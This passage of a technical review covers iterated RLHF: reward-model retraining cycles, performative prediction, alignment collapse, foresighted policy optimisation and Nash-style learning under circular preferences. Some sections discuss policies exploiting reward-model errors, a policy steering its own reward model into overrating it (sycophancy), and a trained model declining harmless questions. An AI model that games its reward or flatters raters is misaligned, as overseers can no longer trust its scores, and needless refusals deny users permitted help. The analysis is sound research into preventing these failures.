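| Return to base policy, latest data only | 2 | −2 | 6 | −10 |
| Carry policy forward, latest data only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Return to base policy, all data | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When the policy's answers are too long, the next reward model learns only that shorter is better, and the policy overcorrects. Keeping older data damps these swings, because each new batch is then a smaller share of the reward model's training data. When the reward model trains on all the data, the policy settles at 0.67, the best length once the penalty for moving is included. More than doubling that penalty would also make the swings die out when the reward model uses only the latest data.

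These swings are not inevitable. Wolf and colleagues saw none when they used the latest data and restarted from the base policy. The example also assumes a linear reward model, which real ones are not, and leaves out the loss of variety that probably hurt the policies carried forward between rounds. Those policies did not cycle either, as their true reward fell and stayed low.

Four rounds could reveal a cycle that repeats every two rounds, but not one that repeats every ten. The experiment took about 53 hours per seed on a single graphics processor, including evaluation. At that rate, twenty rounds would take about eleven days per seed, so a longer test is feasible.

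Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when developers train a policy against it and then retrain it on that policy's answers. The theorem requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the distribution of answers. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, since a small change in the rewards can make a very different policy optimal. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that training will converge, but this doesn't prove that training will cycle.

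Wolf and colleagues used a simulated judge, so they could measure true reward every 300 steps, which would be very expensive with people. But this judge applied the same standards in every round, whereas the crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' project changed over time, and their standards may have changed too. Experiments with a simulated judge also can't show how what people choose differs from what they want. If a policy learns to exploit the judge's errors, its measured true reward rises as if the policy had improved.

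### Fifteen versions of a chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer series at Meta, with fifteen versions of a model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was user engagement. For each version, the team collected recent conversations, trained reward models and then updated the chat model.

Version 12 overoptimised for the reward model. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, it did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In a seven-day test with real users, the share of people who engaged hardly changed, but the amount of engagement among those people fell by 2.9 percent.

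The team then decided to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65 percent, and ideally near 60. This limits how far the policy can move before the next reward model is trained, as a shorter turn would. Versions 13 to 15 raised engagement again. One failure and three later successes are weak evidence for those exact limits, but the disagreement between the two sets of prompts was a useful warning.

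Nie and colleagues report one setback in the eight versions after launch and no repeated rise and fall. However, their tests compared each version with the one before it, so the results would not show whether a new version had returned to the behavior of a much older one. Engagement is also an imperfect goal, since people may spend more time with a chatbot that flatters them.

### Updating both models continuously

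The policy generates the reward model's next training data, as *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) notes, so shorter rounds keep those data closer to what the policy currently writes. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, take this to its limit. Their policy is a version of Google's Gemma with 9 billion parameters, and a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro plays the part of people. They compared four methods:

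- **Offline RLHF** collects all choices on answers from the initial policy, then trains the reward model and the policy once.
- **Periodic RLHF** retrains both models after every 25,600 choices. It keeps all the data and starts again from the initial models, the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.
- **Online RLHF** updates both models after every 64 choices and never restarts them.
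- **Information-directed exploration** adds a measure of the reward model's uncertainty to the online method. A hundred small networks predict which answer the judge will prefer, and the judge sees the pair on which they disagree most.

Periodic RLHF improves as the periods get shorter, but retraining from scratch each time eventually takes too much compute. Online RLHF avoids this retraining, but earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches, with the policy's win rate falling sharply. Developers could go back to a version from before the collapse or use a lower learning rate to delay the collapse, but both remedies gave worse results than the new method in the tests.

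The new method prevents the collapse with a small change to the policy's update. The policy writes two answers, and the reward model estimates the probability p that the first is better. The update raises the log-probability of the first answer with weight

p − ½ + ε

where ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge". The same rule applies to the second answer, with 1 − p in place of p. If p = 0.7, the weights without the nudge are 0.2 and −0.2. With ε = 0.05, they become 0.25 and −0.15. The policy still learns to prefer the better answer, but on balance each update now favours the answers it has just written.

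Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain why. Adding a constant to every weight has no average effect when the answers are random draws from the policy's full distribution. But their method for generating varied answers chooses each word or word fragment from only the five most likely options. Reinforcing these answers raises the total probability of those five options, which may stop the policy from drifting toward unlikely text. If this is why the nudge works, it counteracts drift rather than rotation. The reported collapse is consistent with this explanation, since the win rate fell and the paper describes no later recovery.

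A second safeguard is a KL penalty toward a running average of the policy's recent weights, which slows the policy down.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Not all of this reduction comes from interleaving the updates, because the method also selects more informative pairs. Asghari and colleagues project that with a million choices it would match offline RLHF with a billion. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each, so this projection depends on extrapolating the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

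Online RLHF succeeded without either of the remedies that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. It never returned to the base policy, and its reward model learned from each batch in turn instead of retraining on all of them. The most likely reason it succeeded is that its turns were shorter. Its policy took two steps between reward model updates, while Wolf and colleagues' policy took 6,000. The experiments also differ in model size, training algorithm and safeguards, so a direct test would have to vary only the turn length. It would also need a separate judge to measure the final win rates, because Asghari and colleagues measured them with the same simulator that supplied the training choices.

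## A policy that shapes its own reward model

In iterated RLHF, the policy generates the answers for the reward model's next training set, so it influences the scores it will later receive. Retraining the reward model can then overcorrect, or leave some errors in place because the policy's answers never expose them.

### Retraining as a repeated map

Suppose again that answers differ only in their length x, measured from the base policy's usual length. True quality is x − x²/2, which is the earlier example in smaller units and is still highest at x = 1. The reward model gives a bonus φ per unit of length. A policy that starts from the base model then makes its answers kφ longer, where a weaker KL penalty means a larger k. Around that length, quality rises by 1 − kφ per extra unit, and this is what people's comparisons of the new answers show. Retraining on those comparisons alone gives

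φ′ = 1 − kφ

The bonus is at rest at 1/(1 + k), and each round multiplies its distance from that point by −k.

| k | Bonus φ in rounds 1 to 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 | Settles at 2/3 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | Alternates for ever |
| 1.5 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63, 3.44 | Swings grow without limit |

The diverging lengths in the previous section (2, −2, 6, −10) are the case k = 2. Smaller updates can stop this kind of swing from growing. If retraining moves φ only a fraction s of the way to its new value, the multiplier becomes 1 − s(1 + k), and the swings die out when s is below 2/(1 + k).

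Real reward models have over-corrected for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect one of similar length and a padded correct one, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. An older reward model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. This is not a cycle, because it is a single reversal between different models.

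### When repeated retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Each round retrains the model on the data that the previous model produced. Whether this converges depends on three constants:

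- **ε** is the sensitivity of the data. Moving the model's parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε, measured by how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- **μ** is the minimum strength with which the loss curves upward in the parameters.
- **L** is a limit on how fast the loss's gradient changes as the parameters or the data change.

One round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/μ. Retraining therefore converges to a unique stable point, at a steady percentage per round, if

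ε < μ/L

In the length example, a squared-error loss gives μ = L and ε = k, so the condition becomes k < 1, which is exactly the range in which the swings die out.

Convergence can fail once ε reaches μ/L. Perdomo and colleagues show this with φ′ = 1 + εφ, the length map with its sign changed, so that each round reinforces the previous one instead of over-correcting. At ε = 1 no stable point exists, and above 1 the parameter diverges to infinity without oscillating, unless it starts exactly at the resting point. Smaller updates don't help when ε is above 1, because the multiplier 1 + s(ε − 1) is then above 1 for every positive s.

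Keeping old data also works better against over-correction than against reinforcement. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) analyses a related setting in which ordinary retraining needs a similar ratio to be below 1 in order to settle. It proves that training on an equal mix of the last two datasets raises this limit to about 1.155. In the length example, the same mix raises the limit on k from 1 to 2, and keeping all the data makes the bonus settle for every k. With the reinforcing map, the limit on ε stays at 1. Above that limit, keeping all the data only slows the runaway, so that it grows as a power of the number of rounds instead of exponentially.

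These conditions are hard to check for RLHF. A neural network's loss does not curve upward everywhere in its weights, and reinforcement learning generally violates the sensitivity condition, as described earlier. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) requires the loss to curve upward in the predictions rather than in the weights, and proves convergence for some classes of model under further conditions. It also gives an example, under a slightly different sensitivity condition, in which retraining alternates between two values forever.

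A stable point need not be the best one. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a coin toss and the coin's bias shifts toward the prediction. Suppose the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where both probabilities are 75 percent. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = 1/3, where the model predicts 83 percent and the true probability is 77 percent. Exaggerating the prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this point because it treats the coin's bias as fixed.

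### The steering term

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, treats iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) responds to it. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower, because developers retrain the reward model on the policy's answers.

Let θ be the policy's weights and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's average learned reward minus the KL penalty, and E(θ, φ) is the reward model's average error on the policy's answers. Complete retraining gives the weights φ\*(θ) that minimise this error. A policy that takes retraining into account therefore maximises

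F(θ) = J(θ, φ\*(θ))

The weights θ appear twice in F, so the chain rule gives two terms:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ\*/dθ)

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. The second, the steering term, multiplies the effect of the reward model's weights on the policy's score by the effect of the policy on those weights.

To find dφ\*/dθ, note that the gradient of E with respect to φ is zero after complete retraining. It must still be zero after a small change in the policy and another complete retraining, so

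E_φφ · dφ\* + E_φθ · dθ = 0, which gives dφ\*/dθ = −E_φφ⁻¹E_φθ

E_φφ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to φ, and E_φθ is the matrix of mixed derivatives. The formula requires E to be strongly convex in φ, meaning it curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount. Otherwise there may be several best responses, or the inverse may not exist.

The steering term also has a form that applies to single answers. It gives each answer y a bonus, equal to the rate at which the policy's average score after retraining would rise if y had slightly more weight in the training data. For a reward model r that learns numerical ratings U by squared error, the bonus is

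−(r(y) − U(y)) · ḡᵀH⁻¹∇r(y)

where H is E_φφ, ∇r(y) is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to φ, and ḡ is the average of this gradient over the policy's answers. If training on y moves the policy's other scores in the same direction as the score of y, the last factor is positive. An overrated answer then gets a negative bonus, because retraining on it would lower the policy's future scores.

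### Alignment collapse

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the steering term, so its policy exploits the reward model's errors without accounting for later retraining. Retraining may correct those errors, but by then the policy may be exploiting others. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse.

The paper analyses a simple version exactly. An answer is a list of numbers, and the learned reward is a weighted sum of them. The policy always gives its best response to the current weights, so its answer points in the same direction as the weights. Each update of the reward model uses only that answer, so it rescales the weights without changing their direction, even if the initial direction is wrong. Under the paper's conditions, the policy settles beyond the best point along that direction.

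Training does not cycle in this case, and the failure may be hard to detect from scores. Without weight decay (a pull of the weights toward zero), the learned reward of the final answer equals its true utility, so a developer who checked only the policy's current answers would find no error. The reward model is wrong about answers in other directions, which the policy never tries.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

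The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's objective with a weight γ. The exact term requires the inverse of a huge matrix, so they replace H with the identity matrix. They also replace the average gradient ḡ with the answer's own gradient and use the reward model's current weights instead of the fully retrained ones. The bonus becomes

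−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

This always penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones, most strongly where the score is easiest to change. But it requires knowing the true utility U, and a developer who knew U would not need a reward model.

The second version avoids U by comparing two checkpoints of the reward model. If the reward model takes one small gradient step on y, the answer's score changes by approximately the step size times the bonus above. The change in score can therefore stand in for the bonus:

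corrected score = r_t(y) + γ(r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y))

where t numbers the checkpoints. If the last update lowered an answer's score, the correction lowers it further. For pairwise comparisons, the method uses the change in the difference between two answers' scores to estimate how overconfident the reward model is.

With γ = 1, the corrected score is 2r_t − r_{t−1}, which extrapolates the reward model's last change just as the optimistic method extrapolates gradients. This works only if the next change resembles the last one, which is plausible for small updates. If each round retrains completely, the correction can overshoot. In the length example with k = 0.5, the swings halve each round without the correction but grow by about 37 percent each round with it.

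### Two experiments

In the main simulation, each answer was a point in ten dimensions, and true utility was a bell-shaped function of that point with a maximum of 10. The reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 gradient steps, and the reward model then trained on the latest 50 answers, five of them new. Under ordinary RLHF, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while with FPO it ended close to the peak. The result held over five random seeds.

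The ordinary policy's true utility did not oscillate, although a two-dimensional plot of the policy's path seemed to show oscillations.

The comparison favours FPO because it used the version of the correction that contains U, which gave the policy direct information about true utility that ordinary RLHF did not have. The simulation shows that the correction can work when the error is known, but not that a developer could estimate the error well enough.

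The second experiment tested both versions on a language model. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B, with a billion weights, and the reward model was based on the smaller DeBERTa. Gauthier and colleagues trained only the reward model's final layer. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and then trained on the answer with the highest score, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the original Llama supplied the "true" preferences.

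They then compared the final models on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences, against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2 |
| FPO with two checkpoints, against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6 |
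| FPO with true preferences, against two checkpoints | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8 |

The checkpoint version is the one a developer could use, but the evidence for it is weak. The one-sided p-value was 0.029, but it accounts only for variation between questions. All training runs used the same random seed, and a run with a different seed might reverse such a small advantage. The estimate of the error was fairly good, with the same sign as the true error for 93 percent of candidate answers. The correction changed which answer the policy trained on in 45 percent of iterations.

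Another possible explanation for the larger advantage is that the correction pulls the policy toward text the original Llama would produce, much as a KL penalty does. The correction is based on a "true" utility that was higher when the original Llama gave an answer's words a higher probability, so this utility did not measure truthfulness. A comparison with the untrained Llama would help test this explanation, but the published results compare only the three trained models. They also don't show whether ordinary RLHF made the model worse during training. Some of the wins may also come from caution, since the model trained with true preferences sometimes declined harmless questions, such as what percentage of the brain people use.

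The experiment took about ten hours on a laptop, and Gauthier and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. They found that the convexity assumption failed at all 81 points they checked in the simulation, because the error curved downward in at least one direction. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with the inverse matrix, with an average cosine of 0.956. This suggests the method can tolerate some violation of the assumption, at least in a small network.

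### Why overoptimisation can still fall over rounds

Wolf and colleagues also left out the steering term, yet overoptimisation fell from round to round in their most robust design. Leaving it out is therefore not enough to cause a collapse. The two set-ups differ in several other ways:

| | Most robust design of Wolf and colleagues | Ordinary RLHF in the simulation of Gauthier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
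| Reward model's data | All comparisons so far | The latest 50 answers |
| Policy | Restarts from the base policy each round | Continues from its latest weights |
| Reward model | A language model with 70 or 160 million parameters | Two hidden layers of 32 units |

Gauthier and colleagues varied two of these factors, and their results largely remove the conflict. When the reward model kept all past answers, ordinary RLHF came close to the true optimum. Keeping 500 answers did not reliably prevent collapse, perhaps because they covered only the last 100 of the 4,000 iterations. A reward model that has lost its data on a region can repeat its old errors there.

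A larger reward model, with two layers of 256 units, also largely eliminated the collapse. The formula for the bonus suggests why. If the reward model can match true utility everywhere, r(y) − U(y) is zero and so is the steering term, so ordinary RLHF loses nothing by omitting it. Larger reward models also did better in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues. By contrast, the Llama experiment used one trainable layer and one new comparison per iteration, so it tested FPO where the correction could help most. The benefit may be smaller when developers retrain the whole reward model.

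The simulation did not test restarting the policy, which Wolf and colleagues found helpful even without older data. When they continued training policies without restarting them, the policies declined much like the simulated one, although Wolf and colleagues attribute this decline to lost variety.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how continued training can reduce variety. It proves that repeated preference training without a separate reward model can collapse the policy onto a few answers when updates are aggressive and the data come mostly from the policy itself. It also identifies settings that guarantee stability.

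The reference model has a large effect in their formula. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 75 percent of the time, and one round of training raises A's log-odds by 1. From an even start, the policy then gives A 73 percent of the time. If every round uses the original reference model, that share stays at 73 percent. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, the increases add up, and after five rounds the policy gives A more than 99 percent of the time. People's preferences never changed, so the drift comes entirely from moving the reference.

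### Could a policy steer to its own advantage?

Gauthier and colleagues describe a policy that follows the full gradient as naturally self-correcting, but also write that sycophancy is an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating it. Both can be true, because the full gradient maximises the learned reward after retraining. True quality affects that reward only through people's judgments, so whether the full gradient corrects the policy or encourages sycophancy depends on what kind of judgments they give.

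Suppose people rate each answer on a numerical scale, and the reward model minimises squared error on the current policy's answers. If the reward model includes a constant that training can adjust freely, retraining it fully makes its average reward equal the average rating. The policy can then raise its future score only by earning better ratings or by staying closer to the reference model. The simulation is close to this case, so it makes sense that foresight helped there. The policy could still exploit the raters' mistakes.

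Comparisons between the policy's own answers provide less information. In the length example, such comparisons show only whether slightly longer answers would be better, so complete retraining gives φ = 1 − x. If the reward model scores an answer of the usual length as zero, the learned reward is φx and the steering term is −x. The term therefore makes answers shorter. With k = 2, the resting points are:

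| | Without the steering term | With the steering term |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length x | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Length bonus φ | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Learned reward φx | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| True quality | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The policy with the steering term earns more reward by giving worse answers. Its answers are too short, so people keep preferring the longer answer in each pair, and the bonus for length stays high. A monopolist similarly restricts supply to keep the price up.

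This advantage disappears if people compare each new answer with one of the usual length, because the reward model then learns the true difference in quality and the policy gains nothing by holding back. Gauthier and colleagues assume such comparisons, with the second answer always coming from a fixed reference policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the latest policy wrote both answers.

FPO's simplified correction is also less open to this kind of steering than the exact term. In the exact formula, the factor ḡᵀH⁻¹∇r(y) can be negative, so an overrated answer gets a positive bonus if training on it would raise the scores of the policy's other answers. The simplified version replaces this factor with a squared length, which cannot be negative. It loses some accuracy, but it no longer rewards an answer for its effect on other answers' scores.

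Ordinary RLHF has no steering term, so its gradients do not directly reward a policy for influencing the next reward model. Selection between rounds could still reward this influence. Suppose a developer trains several policies, retrains a reward model on each one's answers, and keeps the policy that scores highest under its own retrained model. The developer is then selecting for F, including any advantage gained by steering.

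## Preferences that run in a circle

The cycles described so far come from how learners respond to each other or how long their turns last. A policy can also cycle because no answer is best under the preferences themselves.

Suppose a chatbot can answer in three styles, A, B and C. People prefer A to B 70 percent of the time, B to C 70 percent of the time, and C to A 70 percent of the time. In each round, the developer trains a new policy to beat the previous one. If the first policy always uses A, the second uses C, the third uses B, and the fourth uses A again. Each new policy wins 70 percent of its comparisons with its predecessor, so every round looks equally successful to the developer, but the model makes no overall progress.

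Comparing each new policy with older ones would reveal the cycle. The third policy beats the second 70 percent of the time but loses to the first 70 percent of the time, and the fourth only ties with the first.

### Why one score cannot represent a circle

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their scores:

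log[P(A beats B)/P(B beats A)] = r(A) − r(B)

Around the circle, these differences always cancel:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

But a 70 percent win has log-odds of 0.85, so the sum in the example is 2.54. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that, in general, scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle.

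The reward model instead learns scores that depend on which pairs people compare. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every style the same score and predicts a 50 percent win rate in each pair. If nobody compares A with C, the model predicts from the other two pairs that A beats C 84 percent of the time, but A actually loses to C 70 percent of the time.

Scores can rank answers wrongly even when preferences don't run in a circle. In an example from Xing, people notice some differences between answers more easily than others. The majority prefers the better answer in all three pairs, but the best-fitting scores still put two of the answers in the wrong order.

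### How consistent people produce a circle

A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose three people rank styles A, B and C from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

The 70 percent example can't come from consistent people alone, though. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the circle, so if everyone were consistent, the three percentages would add up to at most 200. In the example they add up to 210, so at least a tenth of the people must have circular preferences themselves.

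*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's choices if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. It also shows that, with at least three people and many possible answers, at least one cycle is almost certain. This second result assumes random rankings, for example with every ranking equally likely. In that example, the majority choices of three people form a cycle among three given answers only 1 time in 18, but 20 answers contain 1,140 triples, so about 63 of them would be circular on average. Real people's rankings agree more than random ones do, and one cycle among many answers may have little effect on training.

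Combining different measures of quality by vote can also produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and length as voters ranking language models, and found a cycle in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. A subject counted if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models, which is an easy condition to meet.

### A game between two policies

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers together and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. It can therefore represent preferences that run in a circle. In principle it also needs less retraining as the policy changes, because the right prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which policy produced the answers. In practice it may still be inaccurate on unfamiliar answers.

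Two players then play a game by choosing policies π and π′. Both policies answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its policy's answer. The payoffs add up to 1, so the game is in effect zero-sum. At the Nash equilibrium, both players use a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

In the example, this policy uses each style a third of the time. A rival that always uses A wins (50 + 70 + 30)/3 = 50 percent of the time, and the same is true for B and C. Any other mixture loses to some rival more than half the time. For example, if the policy uses A 40 percent of the time and B and C 30 percent each, a rival that always uses C wins 52 percent of the time.

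The Nash equilibrium also responds smoothly to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose combined preferences form a circle. When the groups make up 31.3, 34.3 and 34.3 percent of the population, a policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward always gives the same answer. If the first group grows to 35.3 percent and the others shrink to 32.3 percent each, the policy always gives a different answer, but no answer's probability in the Nash equilibrium changes by more than four percentage points.

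Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the Nash solution mixes answers exactly when no single answer beats every other by majority.

### Self-play and the KL penalty

Because the game is symmetric, one policy can play both sides. In basic self-play, each update raises an answer's log-probability in proportion to how often it beats the current policy's answers. In the three-style game, very small steps keep the product of the three probabilities constant, so the policy circles the equilibrium, as the players do in matching pennies. Steps of finite size make it spiral outward, as in simultaneous training. With suitably small steps, the average policy still approaches the equilibrium.

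Munos and colleagues therefore add KL penalties to the game. The first policy's payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy. This game has exactly one equilibrium. The self-play update becomes

log π_new(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π(y) + ηβ log π₀(y) + η · P(y beats π) + constant

where η is the step size and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor 1 − ηβ supplies the damping.

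Suppose the reference policy uses the three styles equally. Near the equilibrium, self-play converges if η is below 2β/(β² + 0.0133), which is about 1.5 for β = 0.01. If a developer instead trains each policy all the way to its best penalised reply, as in the opening example, the policy keeps moving unless β is above 0.115.

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, changes only the opponent. Instead of the current policy π, each update plays against a mixture proportional to π¹⁻ᵝᵑ · π₀ᵝᵑ, which is slightly closer to the reference. With decreasing steps, the last iterate after T updates satisfies

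KL(π\* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1))

where π\* is the equilibrium of the penalised game. At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates. Munos and colleagues cite a proof that self-play with the KL penalty also converges in the last iterate, but at a speed that depends on the smallest probability the reference gives to any answer. For long answers this probability is tiny. The bound for Nash-MD avoids that dependence.

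In a summarisation test judged by Google's PaLM 2, the best version of Nash-MD beat self-play 59 percent of the time and ordinary RLHF 60 percent. The researchers caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't entirely fair, because the two methods learned from different models of human preference.

Like other penalties toward a fixed reference, this one shifts the equilibrium, and the shift can be large. Suppose the reference uses A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each. With β = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium uses A 58 percent of the time, B 8 percent and C 34 percent. A rival that always uses C beats this policy 60 percent of the time. With β = 0.01, the best rival wins less than 51 percent of the time, but the damping is much weaker.

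### Extragradient preference optimisation

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* applies the trial-step idea from the Dirac-GAN to this game. If an ordinary self-play step leads to a trial policy π̃, the actual update is

log π_new(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π(y) + ηβ log π₀(y) + η · P(y beats π̃) + constant

If N is the number of possible answers and η is at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), the last iterate satisfies

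average KL(π\* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)ᵀ · KL(π\* ‖ π_start) + 4σ² log(3N)/β

where σ measures the noise in the estimated win rates. Without noise, the error bound shrinks by a fixed percentage per update. For three answers and β = 0.1, it halves about every 49 updates at the largest allowed step size. For a thousand answers this takes about 14,000 updates, and a language model can write vastly more than a thousand answers.

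Noise leaves an error that more updates cannot remove, though it does not slow the shrinkage. If a developer estimates each win rate from 25 comparisons, σ is about 0.1. For three answers and β = 0.1, the remaining error could be as large as 0.88, enough to allow a policy that uses one style 89 percent of the time. With 2,500 comparisons per answer, the largest possible error falls to 0.009.

The method can also approach the equilibrium of the original game if β is very small and the reference gives every possible answer the same probability. Such a reference doesn't suit language models, because nearly all possible strings of text are nonsense.

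In the main experiment, a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 answered safety-related prompts, and a second model of the same size supplied the preferences. The best EGPO checkpoint beat the reference policy 77.4 percent of the time, compared with 72.9 percent for Nash-MD and 72.8 percent for self-play with a KL penalty. In direct comparisons, the two best EGPO checkpoints beat self-play 56 to 58 percent of the time and Nash-MD 53 to 56 percent. The same preference model guided the training, selected the checkpoints and judged the results, so some of the gain may be overoptimisation.

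The published win rates put all six methods and the reference in one consistent order, so these preferences don't run in a circle. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* describes them as non-transitive because magnetic preference optimisation did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference but beat Nash-MD directly. That result is hard to reconcile with a single score.

### Proximal-point Nash learning

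*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when self-play updates a model's weights instead of its answer probabilities. It proves that the last iterate converges if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the probabilities respond to the weights. The paper leaves open whether convergence requires this condition or only the proof does, but self-play did not improve steadily in its simulations.

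Their remedy adds another penalty, which pulls both players toward the policy from the previous round, π_k. The first player's payoff in round k + 1 is

P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀) − c · KL(π ‖ π_k) + c · KL(π′ ‖ π_k)

where c sets the strength of the extra pull. The equilibrium of this easier game becomes π_{k+1}. Like Lisa's proximal term, the extra pull moves with the policy, but here it damps rotation. It vanishes when the policy stops changing, so it doesn't move the equilibrium.

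If each round leaves an error of at most ε in solving its game, then

KL(π\* ‖ π_k) ≤ KL(π\* ‖ π_start)/(1 + β/(2c))ᵏ + 2ε/β²

With c = 10β, the first term halves about every 14 rounds. A weaker pull reduces the number of rounds needed but makes each round's game harder to solve. The error from inexact solutions can be large, since at β = 0.1 the bound multiplies ε by 200.

Noise is a problem within each round because the best reply changes with the policy. The proof therefore uses larger and larger batches of comparisons. In the simplest setting, with a table of probabilities and no prompts, a tenfold reduction in the final error takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. With prompts and a suitable class of parameterised policies, the general bound requires about ten thousand times as many for the same reduction. The proof doesn't cover ordinary language models.

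The methods can be compared near the equilibrium of the three-style game. The reference here uses all styles equally, the step size is 1 for the first two methods, and c is 1 for the proximal method:

| KL penalty β | Self-play, change in distance per update | Extragradient, change per update | Proximal point, change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grows by 0.7% | Shrinks by 0.7% | Shrinks by 0.7% |
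| 0.01 | Shrinks by 0.3% | Shrinks by 1.7% | Shrinks by 1.6% |
| 0.1 | Shrinks by 9.3% | Shrinks by 10.7% | Shrinks by 9.6% |

The newer methods help most when the KL penalty is weak. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* reports the same pattern in its simulations. However, an extragradient update needs two rounds of comparisons, and a proximal round must solve a whole game. Smaller steps reduce the advantage, as in the Dirac-GAN. With a step size of 0.1 and β = 0.01, self-play and extragradient updates both shrink the distance by about 0.1 percent.

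For language models, Tiapkin and colleagues use an approximation called Nash Prox, in which the extra pull is toward a running average of the policy's past weights. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, using a small model to supply the preferences and a separate 27-billion-parameter model to judge the results. Nash Prox beat the starting model in 94.3 percent of comparisons, self-play in 56.3 percent and online DPO in 53.4 percent, with a margin of error of 1.7 points for each of the last two figures.

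Online DPO assumes that a single score explains all preferences, yet it beat self-play 52.8 percent of the time. Handling circular preferences was evidently not the most important factor in this experiment.

Nash-MD and EGPO were too slow to include, at an estimated thousand GPU-hours per configuration. In a smaller simulation with a neural network, EGPO's trial step did not stabilise training, and Nash Prox outperformed every other method tested.

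Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a similar remedy for image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. They warn that training a policy to be the best reply to its predecessor can be unstable, so they add a KL penalty for moving away from that predecessor.

### How often preferences actually cycle

The clearest evidence about people comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Xing finds a cyclic component in these votes that is too large to be sampling noise alone, so a single score per model can't fit them exactly. But this doesn't mean that majorities prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A.

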